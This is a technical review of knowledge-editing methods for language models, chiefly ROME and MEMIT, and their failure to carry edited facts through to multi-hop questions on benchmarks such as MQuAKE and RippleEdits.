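# Ripple Effects and Multi-Hop Failures of Knowledge Editing with ROME and MEMIT

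## How ROME and MEMIT change a fact, and what should follow from the change

Knowledge editing changes a trained language model's answers to particular factual questions without retraining the whole model. It is useful because some facts change after the model's training data ends, such as when a prime minister resigns, and full retraining is too expensive to repeat for every change. ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) and MEMIT (Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer), both from 2022, are two of the best-known methods. Both are locate-then-edit methods, which find the layers of the network that seem to hold a fact and then rewrite weights in those layers.

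Models edited with ROME or MEMIT repeat the new fact very reliably, but since 2023 researchers have mostly found that they don't correctly answer questions that depend on it. It is therefore unclear whether such an edit changes the model's knowledge or only the words that tend to follow a name.

### Facts and layers

Researchers write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (United Kingdom, head of government, Boris Johnson). To retrieve the fact from a model, they turn the subject and relation into a prompt, such as "The Prime Minister of the United Kingdom is", and read the words the model produces next. An edit keeps the subject and relation but replaces the object, here with Rishi Sunak.

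The models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carry a vector for each token, its hidden state, up through a stack of layers. Each layer adds the outputs of attention and an MLP (feed-forward network) to that vector. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, while the MLP processes each token separately. The MLP expands the vector with one weight matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and shrinks the result back to the original size with a second matrix, W. ROME changes only W, in a single layer.

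The choice of W goes back to *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), which noted that feed-forward layers have almost the same form as a key-value memory. It conjectured that each key matches a pattern in the input and that its value represents the tokens likely to come next. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) adapts this idea by treating the whole of W as an associative memory. The vector that enters W is the key, the vector W returns is the value, and training has arranged W so that WK ≈ V for a large set of keys K and values V.

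ROME's choice of which layers to edit is based on causal tracing. This method runs the model on a factual prompt, then runs it again with noise added to the subject's name so that the right answer becomes unlikely. It then puts clean hidden states back into the noisy run to see which ones restore the answer. Over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model, restoring middle-layer states at the last token of the subject's name had a strong effect, and the MLP layers there contributed far more of it than attention did. This result led to the hypothesis behind ROME, that a middle MLP layer takes in an encoding of the subject and outputs properties of that subject, which attention in higher layers then copies to the end of the prompt, where the model produces its next word.

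Causal tracing, the "locate" half of ROME, is a weaker guide to where to edit than ROME's success suggests. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) compared tracing results with edit success for 652 facts in GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result for each fact raised that only to 94.8%.

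### One edit with ROME

The first step in an edit is to compute the key, k*. Meng and colleagues run the model on the subject's name preceded by different short random texts, record the vector that enters W at the name's last token each time, and average these vectors. They use random texts because the vector varies with what precedes the name.

The next step is to find v*, the vector that W should return for k* so that the model's next words are "Rishi Sunak". Gradient descent searches for it in at most 20 steps. The search rewards a high probability of the new object after the prompt. It also penalises any shift in how the model continues "United Kingdom is a", which is meant to keep the subject the same kind of thing as before. The model's weights have not changed at this point.

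The last step rewrites the matrix. The new matrix W' must return v* for k* exactly and, within that constraint, disturb the stored pairs as little as possible in the least-squares sense. This has a closed solution:

W' = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, with Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

Here C = KKᵀ is the uncentred covariance of the existing keys, which summarizes the directions that ordinary keys take. Meng and colleagues estimate it from 100,000 keys collected from Wikipedia text. The vector Λ is the difference between the desired value and the value W currently returns, divided by a scalar. The superscript T turns a column into a row, so the update is a column times a row, which gives a rank-one matrix (hence the method's name). When W' is multiplied by k*, the denominator cancels and the result is v*.

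What happens to some other key k? The same multiplication gives

W'k = Wk + s(k) · (v* − Wk*), with s(k) = (C⁻¹k*)ᵀk / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

Every key gets the same change, in a different dose. The dose s(k) is 1 for k* itself.

In a toy case with two-entry vectors, let C be the identity matrix, so that it drops out, and let k* = (1, 0). Suppose W returns (3, 1) for this key and the edit should change that to v* = (1, 5). The gap is (−2, 4). ROME adds it to the first column of W, so W' returns (1, 5). The key (0.2, 0.98) has almost the same length as k* but points in a different direction. The fraction of the gap added to its value is 0.2 × 1 + 0.98 × 0 = 0.2, so the value moves by (−0.4, 0.8), or 20% of the full change. The value for the key (0, 1) does not change.

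So the edit acts where the edited subject's key appears, and its effect weakens as a text's key moves away from k*. The relation affects only v*, not k*. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (2025) supports this for MEMIT, which computes its keys in the same way. When two edits to GPT-J concerned the same subject, their keys had a cosine similarity near 1 (almost the same direction), and the second edit interfered with the first.

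Keys in real models are less tidy than toy ones. *Keys to Robust Edits* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) measured kᵀC⁻¹k*, the numerator of the dose, in Llama 2. Rewording the subject, for instance from "Slovenia" to "Republic of Slovenia", generally cut the normalised similarity from 1.0 to below 0.4. ROME's success rate fell from 100% to 61%, so a partial dose is evidently often, but not reliably, enough to change the answer. The paper also found the opposite problem: text ending in "Kobe" had a key close to Michael Jordan's, so an edit to Jordan would affect that text too. Even when the subject is unchanged, its key changes with the surrounding wording. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared subjects' keys in original and reworded prompts in GPT-J, and found an average cosine similarity of roughly 0.80 at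 layer 5 and 0.50 at layer 25.

Meng and colleagues note that edits work in only one direction, so "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need two separate edits. The same should hold for the prime minister. A prompt that begins with "Rishi Sunak" sends Sunak's key through W, and the edit affects the output only to the extent that this key resembles the United Kingdom's. The formula also doesn't remove Boris Johnson from the rest of the network, and later experiments give reason to doubt that an edit overwrites the old fact at all.

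Other changes may still follow from an edit, because the changed value passes through the later layers and attention can carry it to later tokens, where further processing may use it. After an edit that moved Liberty Island to Scotland, GPT-2 XL wrote that the island's surroundings include Loch Lomond. Meng and colleagues took this as a sign that the model had connected the lake with the island's new location. That may be right, but a value that only makes Scottish words more likely near "Liberty Island" would produce the same sentence, and a handful of samples can't distinguish between the two explanations.

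### Many edits with MEMIT

ROME inserts one fact at a time, and repeated edits damage the model. In *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022) found that sequential ROME edits to GPT-J worked well up to ten facts but began to degrade at 32. Their alternative, MEMIT, inserts a batch of facts at once and spreads the change over several MLP layers (layers 3 to 8 in GPT-J).

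For each fact, gradient descent first looks for a hidden state at layer 8 that would produce the new object. MEMIT then closes the gap between that state and the present one from below. Layer 3 takes on a sixth of the gap. The algorithm recomputes the hidden states, since a change in one layer alters everything above it, and layer 4 takes a fifth of what remains. So it goes on until layer 8 takes the rest. Within each layer the update for the whole batch is

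Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

MEMIT adds Δ to that layer's W. The columns of K₁ are the new keys, and the columns of R are the differences between the target values and W's current outputs for those keys. C₀ is the covariance of the old keys, multiplied by a factor that sets how much weight the old associations get relative to the new ones.

*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains that ROME imposes the new fact as an equality, while MEMIT fits it by least squares, as one term among many. In the toy case, with C₀ as the identity and a single edit, MEMIT's formula closes half the gap for k* and moves the value of (0.2, 0.98) by a tenth of the gap. The update is smaller than ROME's, but the second key's value still changes a fifth as much as the first's. Least squares makes large batches possible. After 10,000 edits to GPT-J, the new object was more probable than the old one in 98.9%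 of cases with MEMIT and in 50.2% with ROME.

### How researchers usually test an edit

The standard tests check whether the model gives the new fact and whether facts about similar subjects are unchanged. CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 records that Meng and colleagues built for ROME, uses false facts, which a model is unlikely to favour before the edit. One record changes the headquarters of Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow. The efficacy test reuses the edit's prompt, "The headquarters of Gazi University is in". The paraphrase test rewords it as "Gazi University is headquartered in". The specificity test asks about other institutions in Ankara, such as the Turkish Red Crescent, which the model should still place there. On GPT-J, ROME scored 99.9% on efficacy, 99.1% on paraphrases and 78.9% on specificity. The unedited model scored 83.0% on specificity.

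These scores somewhat overstate the edit's success. CounterFact counts a success when the new object becomes more probable than the old one, even if the model would write some third word. Yan and colleagues required the new object to be the model's top answer, and ROME scored 100% on direct questions in Llama 2 but only 63.8% on paraphrases. Hase and colleagues note that the paraphrases also keep the subject's exact wording. "Gazi University" appears in every one, so something close to k* reaches W every time. The test therefore varies the sentence around the name but not the name itself, on which the edit depends most.

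The tests also don't cover anything that follows from the edit. If Gazi University is in Glasgow, it is in Scotland, but a model could get full marks while still placing it in Turkey. Zhong, Wu and colleagues (2023) made this objection in *MQUAKE* and built the MQuAKE benchmark around it. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023) did the same in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* with the RippleEdits benchmark.

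### What should follow from a new prime minister

Zhong and colleagues give the example "Who is married to the British prime minister?" Before the edit, the answer follows from two facts, (United Kingdom, head of government, Boris Johnson) and (Boris Johnson, spouse, Carrie Johnson). The edit replaces Boris Johnson with Rishi Sunak in the first fact, so the answer has to change to Akshata Murty, even though the edit didn't change any facts about marriages.

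This is a multi-hop question, which means that answering it requires a chain of two or more facts, called hops, where the object of each is the subject of the next. The prime minister, whom the question never names, is the bridge entity, which is what *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) calls the entity that the first hop yields and the second hop starts from. Changing the prime minister is a first-hop edit. Giving Boris Johnson a different wife would be a second-hop edit for the same question. The two edits may behave differently, since the question mentions Britain, though not under the name "United Kingdom", but contains no token of Boris Johnson's name at which his key could appear.

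Cohen and colleagues use the wider term "ripple effect" for all the facts a model must add, change or drop to stay consistent with an edit. The size of the effect varies greatly. An edit that moves Rome from Italy to France should also change the Colosseum's country and the language spoken around it, while one that gives the musician Prince another sibling requires few other changes.

Often nobody can say exactly what belongs in that set. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, point out that editing inherits an old problem from the philosophy of belief revision, which is that new information is commonly consistent with several possible worlds. If Obama and Trudeau turn out to be compatriots, they could both be American or both be Canadian. If the prime minister no longer lives at 10 Downing Street, the new address is still unknown. A model that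 gives an odd answer about such a case has not clearly made a mistake. Some of the literature's own examples are similarly uncertain. Cohen and colleagues write that a new team for the footballer Lionel Messi might also change his country of residence, which is likely but doesn't strictly follow.

The question about the prime minister's spouse is a cleaner test because only one answer is consistent with both the edit, which makes Sunak prime minister, and the unedited fact of whom he married. It still assumes that the model had already learned whom Sunak married. If it hadn't, we can't infer anything about the edit from a wrong answer.

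## Benchmark tests of entailed facts: MQuAKE and RippleEdits

MQuAKE uses only multi-hop questions to test what follows from an edit. RippleEdits covers more kinds of consequences and also checks whether facts close to the edit stay unchanged.

### Multi-hop questions in MQuAKE

Zhong and colleagues took their facts from Wikidata, a public database of fact triples. They kept 37 common relations and the most common 20% of entities, and linked the triples into chains of two, three or four facts. They discarded chains containing a fact that GPT-J couldn't recall from a direct question. GPT-3.5-turbo then worded each chain as a question in three different ways. An item counts as correct if the model being tested gives the right answer to any of the three.

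One question is who created the official language of the place where the Finnish politician Matti Vanhanen worked. He worked in Helsinki, where the official language is Finnish, and Wikidata lists Mikael Agricola as the creator of Finnish. The edit changes Helsinki's official language to Black Speech, which J. R. R. Tolkien invented for his novels, so the right answer becomes Tolkien. MQuAKE-CF (for "counterfactual") uses false edits like this one, and a question can depend on up to four of them. MQuAKE-T has 1,868 questions, each depending on one edit that reflects a real change in the world.

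Zhong and colleagues edited GPT-J for one question at a time. On direct questions about the facts in MQuAKE-CF, the model was right 88.3% of the time after ROME and 96.2% after MEMIT. On the multi-hop questions it scored 7.4% and 7.0%. (These figures come from the corrected version of the paper, which followed the discovery of errors in the dataset.)

Before the edit, GPT-J answered only 40.5% of these questions correctly, measured against the original answers. It knew every fact in the chains, but a model can recall two facts separately and still fail to combine them. The edit is therefore responsible for at most the drop from 40.5% to about 7%.

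The 40.5% figure may be slightly too high a standard for the edited model, because training text sometimes links the two ends of a real chain directly, which lets a model answer without working out the steps between them. Training text probably doesn't link Vanhanen to Tolkien. Failure to recall the edited facts explains little of the fall in accuracy. If MEMIT's 96.2% applied independently to each of four hops, and the model combined facts as well as it did before, it would still answer about 35% of the questions correctly (0.962⁴ × 40.5%).

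Zhong and colleagues also had the model write out intermediate steps before answering (chain of thought). The unedited model's score hardly changed, at 39.5%, but ROME's rose to 19.9%, about half that baseline, and MEMIT's to 11.8%. ROME gained more even though its edits were less reliable on direct questions.

The results are worse for real updates. On MQuAKE-T, both ROME and MEMIT reduced accuracy from 34.3% to 0.3%, or about six correct answers to 1,868 questions.

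### Errors in the MQuAKE data

These numbers may be unreliable because MQuAKE itself contains errors. In *MQUAKE-REMASTERED*, Zhong, Lu and colleagues (2025) reported that up to 33% or 76% of its questions and answers were corrupted, depending on the part of the dataset and how the test is run.

The 33% applies to a widely used subset of 3,000 MQuAKE-CF questions when all their edits are in force at once. Another question in this subset is who created the official language of the city where the game developer Housemarque has its headquarters. The city is again Helsinki, but this question's edit makes William Shakespeare the creator of Finnish, so the answer key has Shakespeare. If the edit from the Vanhanen question is also in force, Helsinki's language is Black Speech and the answer should be Tolkien, so a model that applies both edits perfectly is marked wrong. Zhong, Lu and colleagues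 found such clashes in 998 of the 3,000 questions. They found 14 with the edits for 100 questions in force, and none with the edits for a single question.

The 76% is 1,421 of the 1,868 questions in MQuAKE-T. It applies when the edits for 100 questions are in force and the test also includes the other questions, with their old answers. An edit for one question can then change the right answer to another. In MQuAKE-CF, for example, one edit makes the Indian actor Kamal Haasan a US citizen, but the answer key for a different question still places his country of citizenship in Asia. These conflicts don't affect the original results, because Zhong, Wu and colleagues tested only the questions whose edits they had made.

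The same audit found that after edits for 500 of MQuAKE-T's 1,868 questions were applied, 1,327 of the remaining 1,368 questions depended on a fact that one of those edits had changed. MQuAKE-T must therefore reuse a small number of edits many times, so the score of 0.3% rests on less varied evidence than the number of questions suggests.

Some questions leave out part of their chain, a different error that can affect the single-question results. One chain goes from the theologian Albert Mohler to his employer and then to the employer's religion, but all three wordings ask for Mohler's religion. An edit to the employer has no bearing on that question. Zhong, Lu and colleagues counted 672 such cases among the original 3,000 questions and 633 in the corrected subset, which was used for the 7.4% figure. They flagged a question when it contained none of the listed synonyms for one of its relations.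 The lists were incomplete, so the count may be somewhat too high.

If all 633 questions were unanswerable after the edit, ROME's 222 correct answers out of 3,000 (7.4%) would all come from the other 2,367 questions, where its score would be 9.4%. The baseline could change as well, since the unedited model might do unusually well on questions with a missing hop. If it answered all 633 correctly, its score on the other questions would be 24.6%, compared with 40.5% on all 3,000. ROME's score would still be well under half of that 24.6%. The size of the drop is therefore uncertain, but these errors can't account for it.

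Zhong, Lu and colleagues also tested ROME on 6,334 MQuAKE-CF questions that they selected to be free of clashes. It scored below 1% on each of three models, including Llama 3. This is weak evidence about ripple effects because they applied the edits for at least 100 questions together, and ROME already damages GPT-J after a few dozen edits. The scores also covered questions that no edit should have affected.

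### Six kinds of consequence in RippleEdits

Cohen and colleagues also started from Wikidata and wrote question templates and logical rules by hand for 54 relations. The abstract gives the benchmark's size as 5,000 edits, but the data table lists 4,000. Of these, 2,000 are "recent" edits, true facts added or changed in Wikidata after July 2022, too late for the older models to have learned them. The other 2,000 are false, such as one that makes London the capital of France. Half of the false edits ("random") concern entities from across the database, and half ("popular") concern subjects with heavily viewed Wikipedia pages.

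Each edit has about 19 to 27 queries on average, which fall under six criteria. The table illustrates each criterion with an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling, Nicholas Carminowe. The last three columns give ROME's accuracy on GPT-J, in percent.

| Criterion | What should hold after the edit | Recent | Random | Popular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Prince is a sibling of Nicholas Carminowe | 15.2 | 53.8 | 5.5 |
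| Compositionality I (first-hop edit) | The professions of Prince's siblings include Carminowe's | 29.5 | 40.8 | 44.1 |
| Compositionality II (second-hop edit) | The siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records include Carminowe | 50.5 | 49.9 | 21.0 |
| Subject aliasing | Prince Roger Nelson has the new sibling too | 90.3 | 93.8 | 98.6 |
| Preservation | Tyka Nelson is still Prince's sibling | 99.4 | 15.2 | 99.0 |
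| Relation specificity | Prince's mother is the same as before | 60.0 | 39.4 | 22.3 |

Cohen and colleagues excluded edits that failed on the direct question. They also excluded queries that the model couldn't answer before the edit. For example, before asking about a person's new siblings, they checked that the model could name the new mother's children. For GPT-J, this second filter removed about two thirds of the queries on recent and random edits and a quarter of those on popular ones. A wrong answer in RippleEdits is therefore less likely to reflect something the model never learned, which makes it clearer evidence against the edit than a wrong answer in MQuAKE.

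The filter also helps explain why ROME does better on RippleEdits. Its scores on GPT-J for the two compositional criteria range from 21.0% to 50.5%, against 7.4% in MQuAKE. RippleEdits also has at most two hops and one edit per question, and it accepts an answer if the right name appears anywhere in the next 20 tokens. Dividing MQuAKE's 7.4% by its baseline of 40.5%, to allow roughly for questions that the model could never answer, gives 18%, which is not far below 21.0%.

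Cohen and colleagues report averages of 38 to 66 over the six criteria across models and methods, though their tables include one higher average, 71.4 for ROME on recent edits to GPT-NeoX, a 20-billion-parameter model. These averages overstate how well the edits produce consequences. Alias scores were at least 86.8 in every setting, but alias queries test the edited fact itself under another name. Preservation counts for a sixth of the average, although it has only about one query for every two edits. For popular edits to GPT-J, ROME's overall average is 48.4, while its mean on logical generalization and the two compositional criteria is 23.5.

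The alias scores seem to conflict with the finding by Yan and colleagues that ROME's success in Llama 2 fell to 61% when they reworded the subject, but the models and scoring differ. RippleEdits discards failed edits and accepts the right name anywhere in a short continuation, so it probably counts many cases as correct even though the edit has only part of its effect on the altered key.

On logical generalization, ROME scored 53.8% for random entities and 5.5% for popular ones. Cohen and colleagues suggest that popular entities are harder because more facts depend on them. The gap is in the same direction on all the other models they tested, but I doubt popularity explains all of it, because recent edits scored only 15.2% even though their subjects are nearly as obscure as the random ones. The three groups also contain different relations, and the filter removes a different share of queries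 from each.

Neither hop is consistently harder to edit. On GPT-J, first-hop edits did worse than second-hop edits for recent facts and better for popular ones. The editing methods also have different strengths. MEND, which trains a separate network to turn gradients into edits, scored 39.1% on logical generalization in GPT-2, against 26.5% for ROME and 29.0% for MEMIT. On the two compositional criteria, MEND scored 17.0% and 13.6%, while ROME and MEMIT scored between 35% and 39%.

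Cohen and colleagues then read 200 failures of ROME on each of three models. The model repeated the old answer in only 20.5% (LLaMA) to 27% (GPT-2) of them. In 31% to 45%, it produced text such as "unknown" or "a mystery" instead of an answer, and in the remaining 34.5% to 42%, it gave another wrong answer or unrelated text.

This is evidence against the simplest version of the claim that an edit leaves the rest of the model's knowledge unchanged. If the edit attached a new name to the United Kingdom and changed nothing else, most failures should be old answers. On relation specificity and preservation queries, however, the old answer is correct, so a failure can never be an old answer. If the sample included such queries, old answers made up more than 20.5% to 27% of the failures on facts that should have changed.

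### Newer models

*CaKE* (Yao, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested ROME, MEMIT and AlphaEdit on the corrected MQuAKE-CF subset, using Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, two open-weight models from 2024. AlphaEdit is a later locate-then-edit method that changes the weights only in directions that leave the outputs for a sample of existing keys unchanged. The table lists the multi-hop accuracies from *CaKE*, in percent, alongside those of Zhong, Wu and colleagues for GPT-J.

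| Model | Before editing | ROME | MEMIT | AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 40.5 | 7.4 | 7.0 | not tested |
| Llama 3 8B | 28.6 | 15.5 | 10.0 | 8.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 39.5 | 8.8 | 9.6 | 10.5 |

Every edited model scores well below its baseline, although Llama 3 edited with ROME still reaches just over half of its baseline score. The comparison with GPT-J is imperfect because Zhong, Wu and colleagues chose facts that GPT-J could recall. Before editing, Llama 3 answered 78.4% of the single-hop questions correctly and Qwen2.5 answered 72.8%, so some of their multi-hop failures involve facts they could not recall even before editing.

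Damage to the model might also contribute to the low multi-hop accuracy. ROME lowered Qwen2.5's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, from 71.8% to 63.4%, and its score on the GSM8k arithmetic problems from 82.3% to 72.2%. But MEMIT left both scores almost unchanged, and multi-hop accuracy after its edits was still only 9.6%.

Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 did not repeat GPT-J's collapse on the real updates in MQuAKE-T. Qwen2.5 scored 15.6% before editing and between 17.2% and 18.5% after, depending on the method. Llama 3 scored 5.3% before editing, then 8.4% with ROME, 3.7% with MEMIT and 1.0% with AlphaEdit. These baselines are so low that the scores had little room to fall. The newer models may also have learned some of the updates in training, in which case their scores before editing don't measure the same thing as GPT-J's.

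*Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher logical generalization scores on the popular edits of RippleEdits. On Llama 3 8B, ROME scored 53.8%, MEMIT 58.3% and AlphaEdit 60.5%. ROME also scored 52.6% on GPT-J, where Cohen and colleagues had measured 5.5% with the same method on the same part of the benchmark, so the newer model does not explain the difference.

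The difference lies mainly in what the researchers edited. Cohen and colleagues inserted one fact and asked about its consequences. Huang and colleagues generated related facts for each edit, including ones that should change with it, and had every method insert those too. Their scores therefore show how well a method can write a group of related facts into a model, but are weak evidence of whether one edit spreads to the others. Huang and colleagues also applied 839 edit requests in sequence, ten at a time, and counted every request, including those that failed. This may be why ROME's alias score on GPT-J was 62.9%, compared with 98.6% in the original test.

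Inserting the related facts did not protect the facts that should have stayed the same. In a separate analysis of GPT-J, Huang and colleagues found that ROME and MEMIT each changed the model's answers from right to wrong for about 66% of such facts, and AlphaEdit did so for 71%.

These studies report no comparable results for ROME or MEMIT on a much larger model. Cohen and colleagues found that ROME's average score on RippleEdits rose with model size, from 345 million parameters to 20 billion. Yao and colleagues included a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 in their experiments but lacked the computing power to run the locate-then-edit methods on it.

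## Experiments inside edited models: why the change does not spread

Suppose an edit changes the capital of Spain from Madrid to Hartford. The model then answers Hartford when asked for Spain's capital, but still answers Madrid when asked for the capital of Pablo Picasso's country of citizenship. This example, from *Locate-then-edit for Multi-hop Factual Recall under Knowledge Editing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024), is a second-hop edit because the model has to get from Picasso to Spain before it can use the edited fact.

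There are two main explanations for the failure. One is that the model looks up the second fact in later layers, which the edit did not change. The other is that the edit suppresses the old fact with a stronger signal but doesn't remove it, so the old fact comes back wherever that signal is missing.

### Where the model looks up the second fact

Zhang and colleagues first studied unedited GPT-J on two-hop questions from MQuAKE-CF. They used the logit lens, which multiplies a layer's hidden state by the output matrix, as if that layer were the last, to see which words that state makes most likely. At the last token of the question, the bridge entity (Spain, in the example) was strongest in layers 15 to 17 and the answer in layers 21 to 24. When the question named Spain directly, no such peak appeared before the answer.

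Zhang and colleagues then altered the hidden state at that token so that it favoured the bridge entity's name as little as possible. This lowered the final probability of the answer in layers 17 to 19, while the same operation on an unrelated word had no clear effect. A similar change to the MLP outputs had an effect in layers 17 to 21. From this, they concluded that the model retrieves second-hop facts from deeper MLP layers than those it uses when a question names the subject.

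The MLP result is the weaker of the two, because the experiment measured the answer's probability at the altered MLP output, not at the end of the model. The output matrix probably represents "Spain" and "Madrid" with overlapping vectors, so removing one could weaken the other even in a layer that retrieves nothing.

Biran and colleagues found a similar order in unedited Llama and Pythia models. In the 40-layer LLaMA 2 13B, they could first read the bridge entity at around layer 8 on average, at the end of the phrase that describes it, and the answer at around layer 17, at the end of the question. They suggest that a model can fail by "hopping too late", identifying the bridge entity only when the remaining layers no longer contain the second fact.

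To test this, they copied a hidden state from a later layer back into an earlier one, so that it passed through the layers in between a second time. This produced the right answer for 32% to 66% of the failed questions, depending on the model and the token. They counted a question as a success if any pair of layers worked, so these figures are an upper limit on how often lateness caused the failure.

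Edits to early layers have the same problem. MEMIT changes layers 3 to 8 of GPT-J, but in the Picasso question "Spain" does not become prominent at the last token until about layer 15, after the computation there has passed the edited weights. A first-hop edit avoids this because the question names the edited subject, so the subject's key reaches those weights as usual.

The depth explanation therefore predicts that first-hop edits spread much better than second-hop edits. Zhang and colleagues tested this on GPT-J with PMET, another locate-then-edit method that changes early MLP layers. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, ran the same test with AlphaEdit on three newer models. The table gives the accuracies from both studies on two-hop questions, in percent.

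| Model and method | First-hop edit | Second-hop edit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, PMET | 64.3 | 2.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, AlphaEdit | 58 | 9 |
| Llama 3 8B, AlphaEdit | 30 | 6 |
| Qwen3 8B, AlphaEdit | 39 | 12 |

The gap is large in every model. Some of the first-hop groups are small (23 questions for Llama 3), but Shi also tested 213 questions with first-hop edits on each model. AlphaEdit scored 53%, 46% and 48% on these questions, and the unedited models scored 54%, 51% and 52% on the same chains with the original facts. First-hop edits therefore spread almost as well as facts learned in ordinary training.

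AlphaEdit's overall accuracy on Shi's main set of two-hop questions was still only 10% to 19%. For Qwen2.5, 241 of the 300 questions in that set ended in an edited fact, the kind AlphaEdit fails on, so a low overall score can come largely from the mix of questions.

Shi also looked at the hidden state where the question finishes describing the bridge entity. In Qwen2.5 after AlphaEdit, this state was closer to the model's usual representation of the new entity than of the old one in 68% of the layers from which the second hop reads it. This is evidence that, at least for first-hop edits, the change often reaches a representation that later steps use and does not only affect which words follow a name.

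Second-hop edits look much more like the Picasso example. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-J on 786 MQuAKE questions in which the edited fact came at the end of the chain, and it gave the original answer 44.3% of the time before editing and 41.9% after PMET. When the edited fact came at the start, that rate fell from 38.4% to 23.6%. Original answers made up about a quarter or less of the ROME failures that Cohen and colleagues read, but they did not separate first-hop from second-hop edits in that sample.

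### Moving the edit to deeper layers

If depth is the problem, an edit at a later layer should help with the second hop. He et al. tested this by applying ROME at different layers of GPT-J, using 240 two-hop questions for first-hop edits and 359 for second-hop edits. The table's last column gives accuracy on a reworded direct question about the second-hop edits. All figures are percentages.

| Edited layers | First-hop edits | Second-hop edits | Average of the two | Direct question, second-hop edits |
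|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.3 | 3.9 | 16.1 | 79.7 |
| 10 | 22.5 | 6.7 | 14.6 | 72.1 |
| 15 | 14.2 | 8.9 | 11.6 | 52.6 |
| 20 | 3.3 | 10.0 | 6.7 | 28.1 |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17 and 20 | 23.3 | 39.8 | 31.6 | 91.6 |

First-hop edits work best in early layers and second-hop edits in late ones, as the depth explanation predicts. The measured gain for second-hop edits is small partly because late edits also fail more often on the reworded direct question, since the subject's key varies more with the wording in later layers. Dividing two-hop accuracy by direct-question accuracy roughly corrects for this and gives 5% at layer 5 and 36% at layer 20.

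No single layer suits both kinds of edit, so He and colleagues copied each fact into several layers, a method they call redundant editing. With six layers, average accuracy rose from 16.1% to 31.6%. All the improvement came from second-hop edits, and first-hop edits did slightly worse than with layer 5 alone.

The side effects were severe. On CounterFact, specificity fell from 76.3% to 17.0%, so for most similar subjects the model now gave the new object a higher probability than the correct one. The fluency score, which drops when a model's text is repetitive, fell from 620.9 to 289.8.

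This damage also makes the accuracy gain harder to interpret. After a second-hop edit, the right answer to the two-hop question is the new object. A model that outputs "Hartford" whenever a question mentions a capital would get the Picasso question right without connecting Picasso to Spain. The fall in specificity suggests that some of the 39.8% comes from such overuse. Overusing the new object can't raise accuracy after first-hop edits, because the right answer is then a different entity, and accuracy after those edits didn't improve.

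Zhang and colleagues' more targeted method, IFMET, first edits early layers with the usual prompt, "The capital city of Spain is". It then edits deeper layers with a two-hop prompt that never names Spain, such as "The capital city of the country where Barcelona is located is". On 3,000 MQuAKE questions with chain of thought, IFMET scored 31.0%, ROME 18.1% and MEMIT 12.3%. The unedited model scored 42.8% on the original answers.

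Ablations of IFMET, which change one part of the method at a time, show that editing deeper layers is not enough by itself. On a smaller set of questions, PMET scored 15.9% and IFMET scored 28.4%. Editing the deeper layers with the ordinary single-hop prompt scored only 17.7%, and editing early layers with the two-hop prompt scored 15.1%.

The update formula suggests why both parts matter. An edit affects the second hop only if a vector representing Spain passes through the edited matrix and resembles the key the edit was computed for. Early layers mostly fail the first condition because the model has not yet identified the country as Spain. Deeper layers can meet it, but the vector they form from a description of Spain may differ considerably from the key produced by the word "Spain". The two-hop prompt instead supplies a key formed from a description.

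IFMET improved on PMET's accuracy both when the edited fact came at the end of the chain and when it came at the start. Without chain of thought, accuracy rose from 6.5% to 33.4% in the first case and from 12.1% to 20.2% in the second. But Zhang and colleagues built the two-hop prompts from MQuAKE's own fact triples, so some of the improvement may come from the prompts' resemblance to the test questions.

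### Suppression of the old fact

The second explanation concerns what happens to "Madrid". In *One Mask to Rule Them All*, Kholmovaia, Youssef and colleagues (2026) tested whether the old fact is still in the model by trying to undo many edits in the same way. They trained a single mask, which sets certain weights in the edited matrix to zero, to work on 3,000 different ROME edits to GPT-2 XL. The training favoured a mask that made the original object more probable than the new one, removed few weights, and kept the model's behaviour close to the original.

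The mask removed 10% of the weights in the edited matrix. On 1,700 edits not used in its training, it made the original object more probable again in 82% of cases, and in 77% the model's top prediction matched that of the unedited model. It also reversed 77% of edits to relations absent from the training set. A mask for MEMIT reversed 74% of unseen edits to GPT-2 XL. Results for the two methods on the newer models Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 were similar or somewhat weaker, at 68% to 79%.

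A mask cannot contain the original answers to 1,700 questions it was not trained on, so the model must still hold most of those facts. This is not very surprising for ROME, since it edits only one matrix. It is more surprising that so many unrelated edits depend on the same positions in that matrix.

Kholmovaia and colleagues then tried to make new edits with the mask already in place, and the success rate fell from 98% to 38%. Because some edits still succeed without the masked weights, they go too far in calling these weights necessary for editing.

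Kholmovaia and colleagues measured how much each layer's attention and MLP contribute to the predicted object. In GPT-2 XL, the edited MLP layer's contribution was 35 times larger than normal. Attention in later layers also contributed far more than usual, while later MLP layers behaved much as they had for the original fact. The mask removed most of the extra attention. The researchers therefore argue that the edit works by writing an unusually strong signal that later attention layers weight too heavily, which prevents the old fact from reaching the output.

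They also say that this explains why edits fail to spread, but that is an inference their experiments don't test. They used direct CounterFact prompts and a general measure of language modelling, with no multi-hop questions or other ripple queries.

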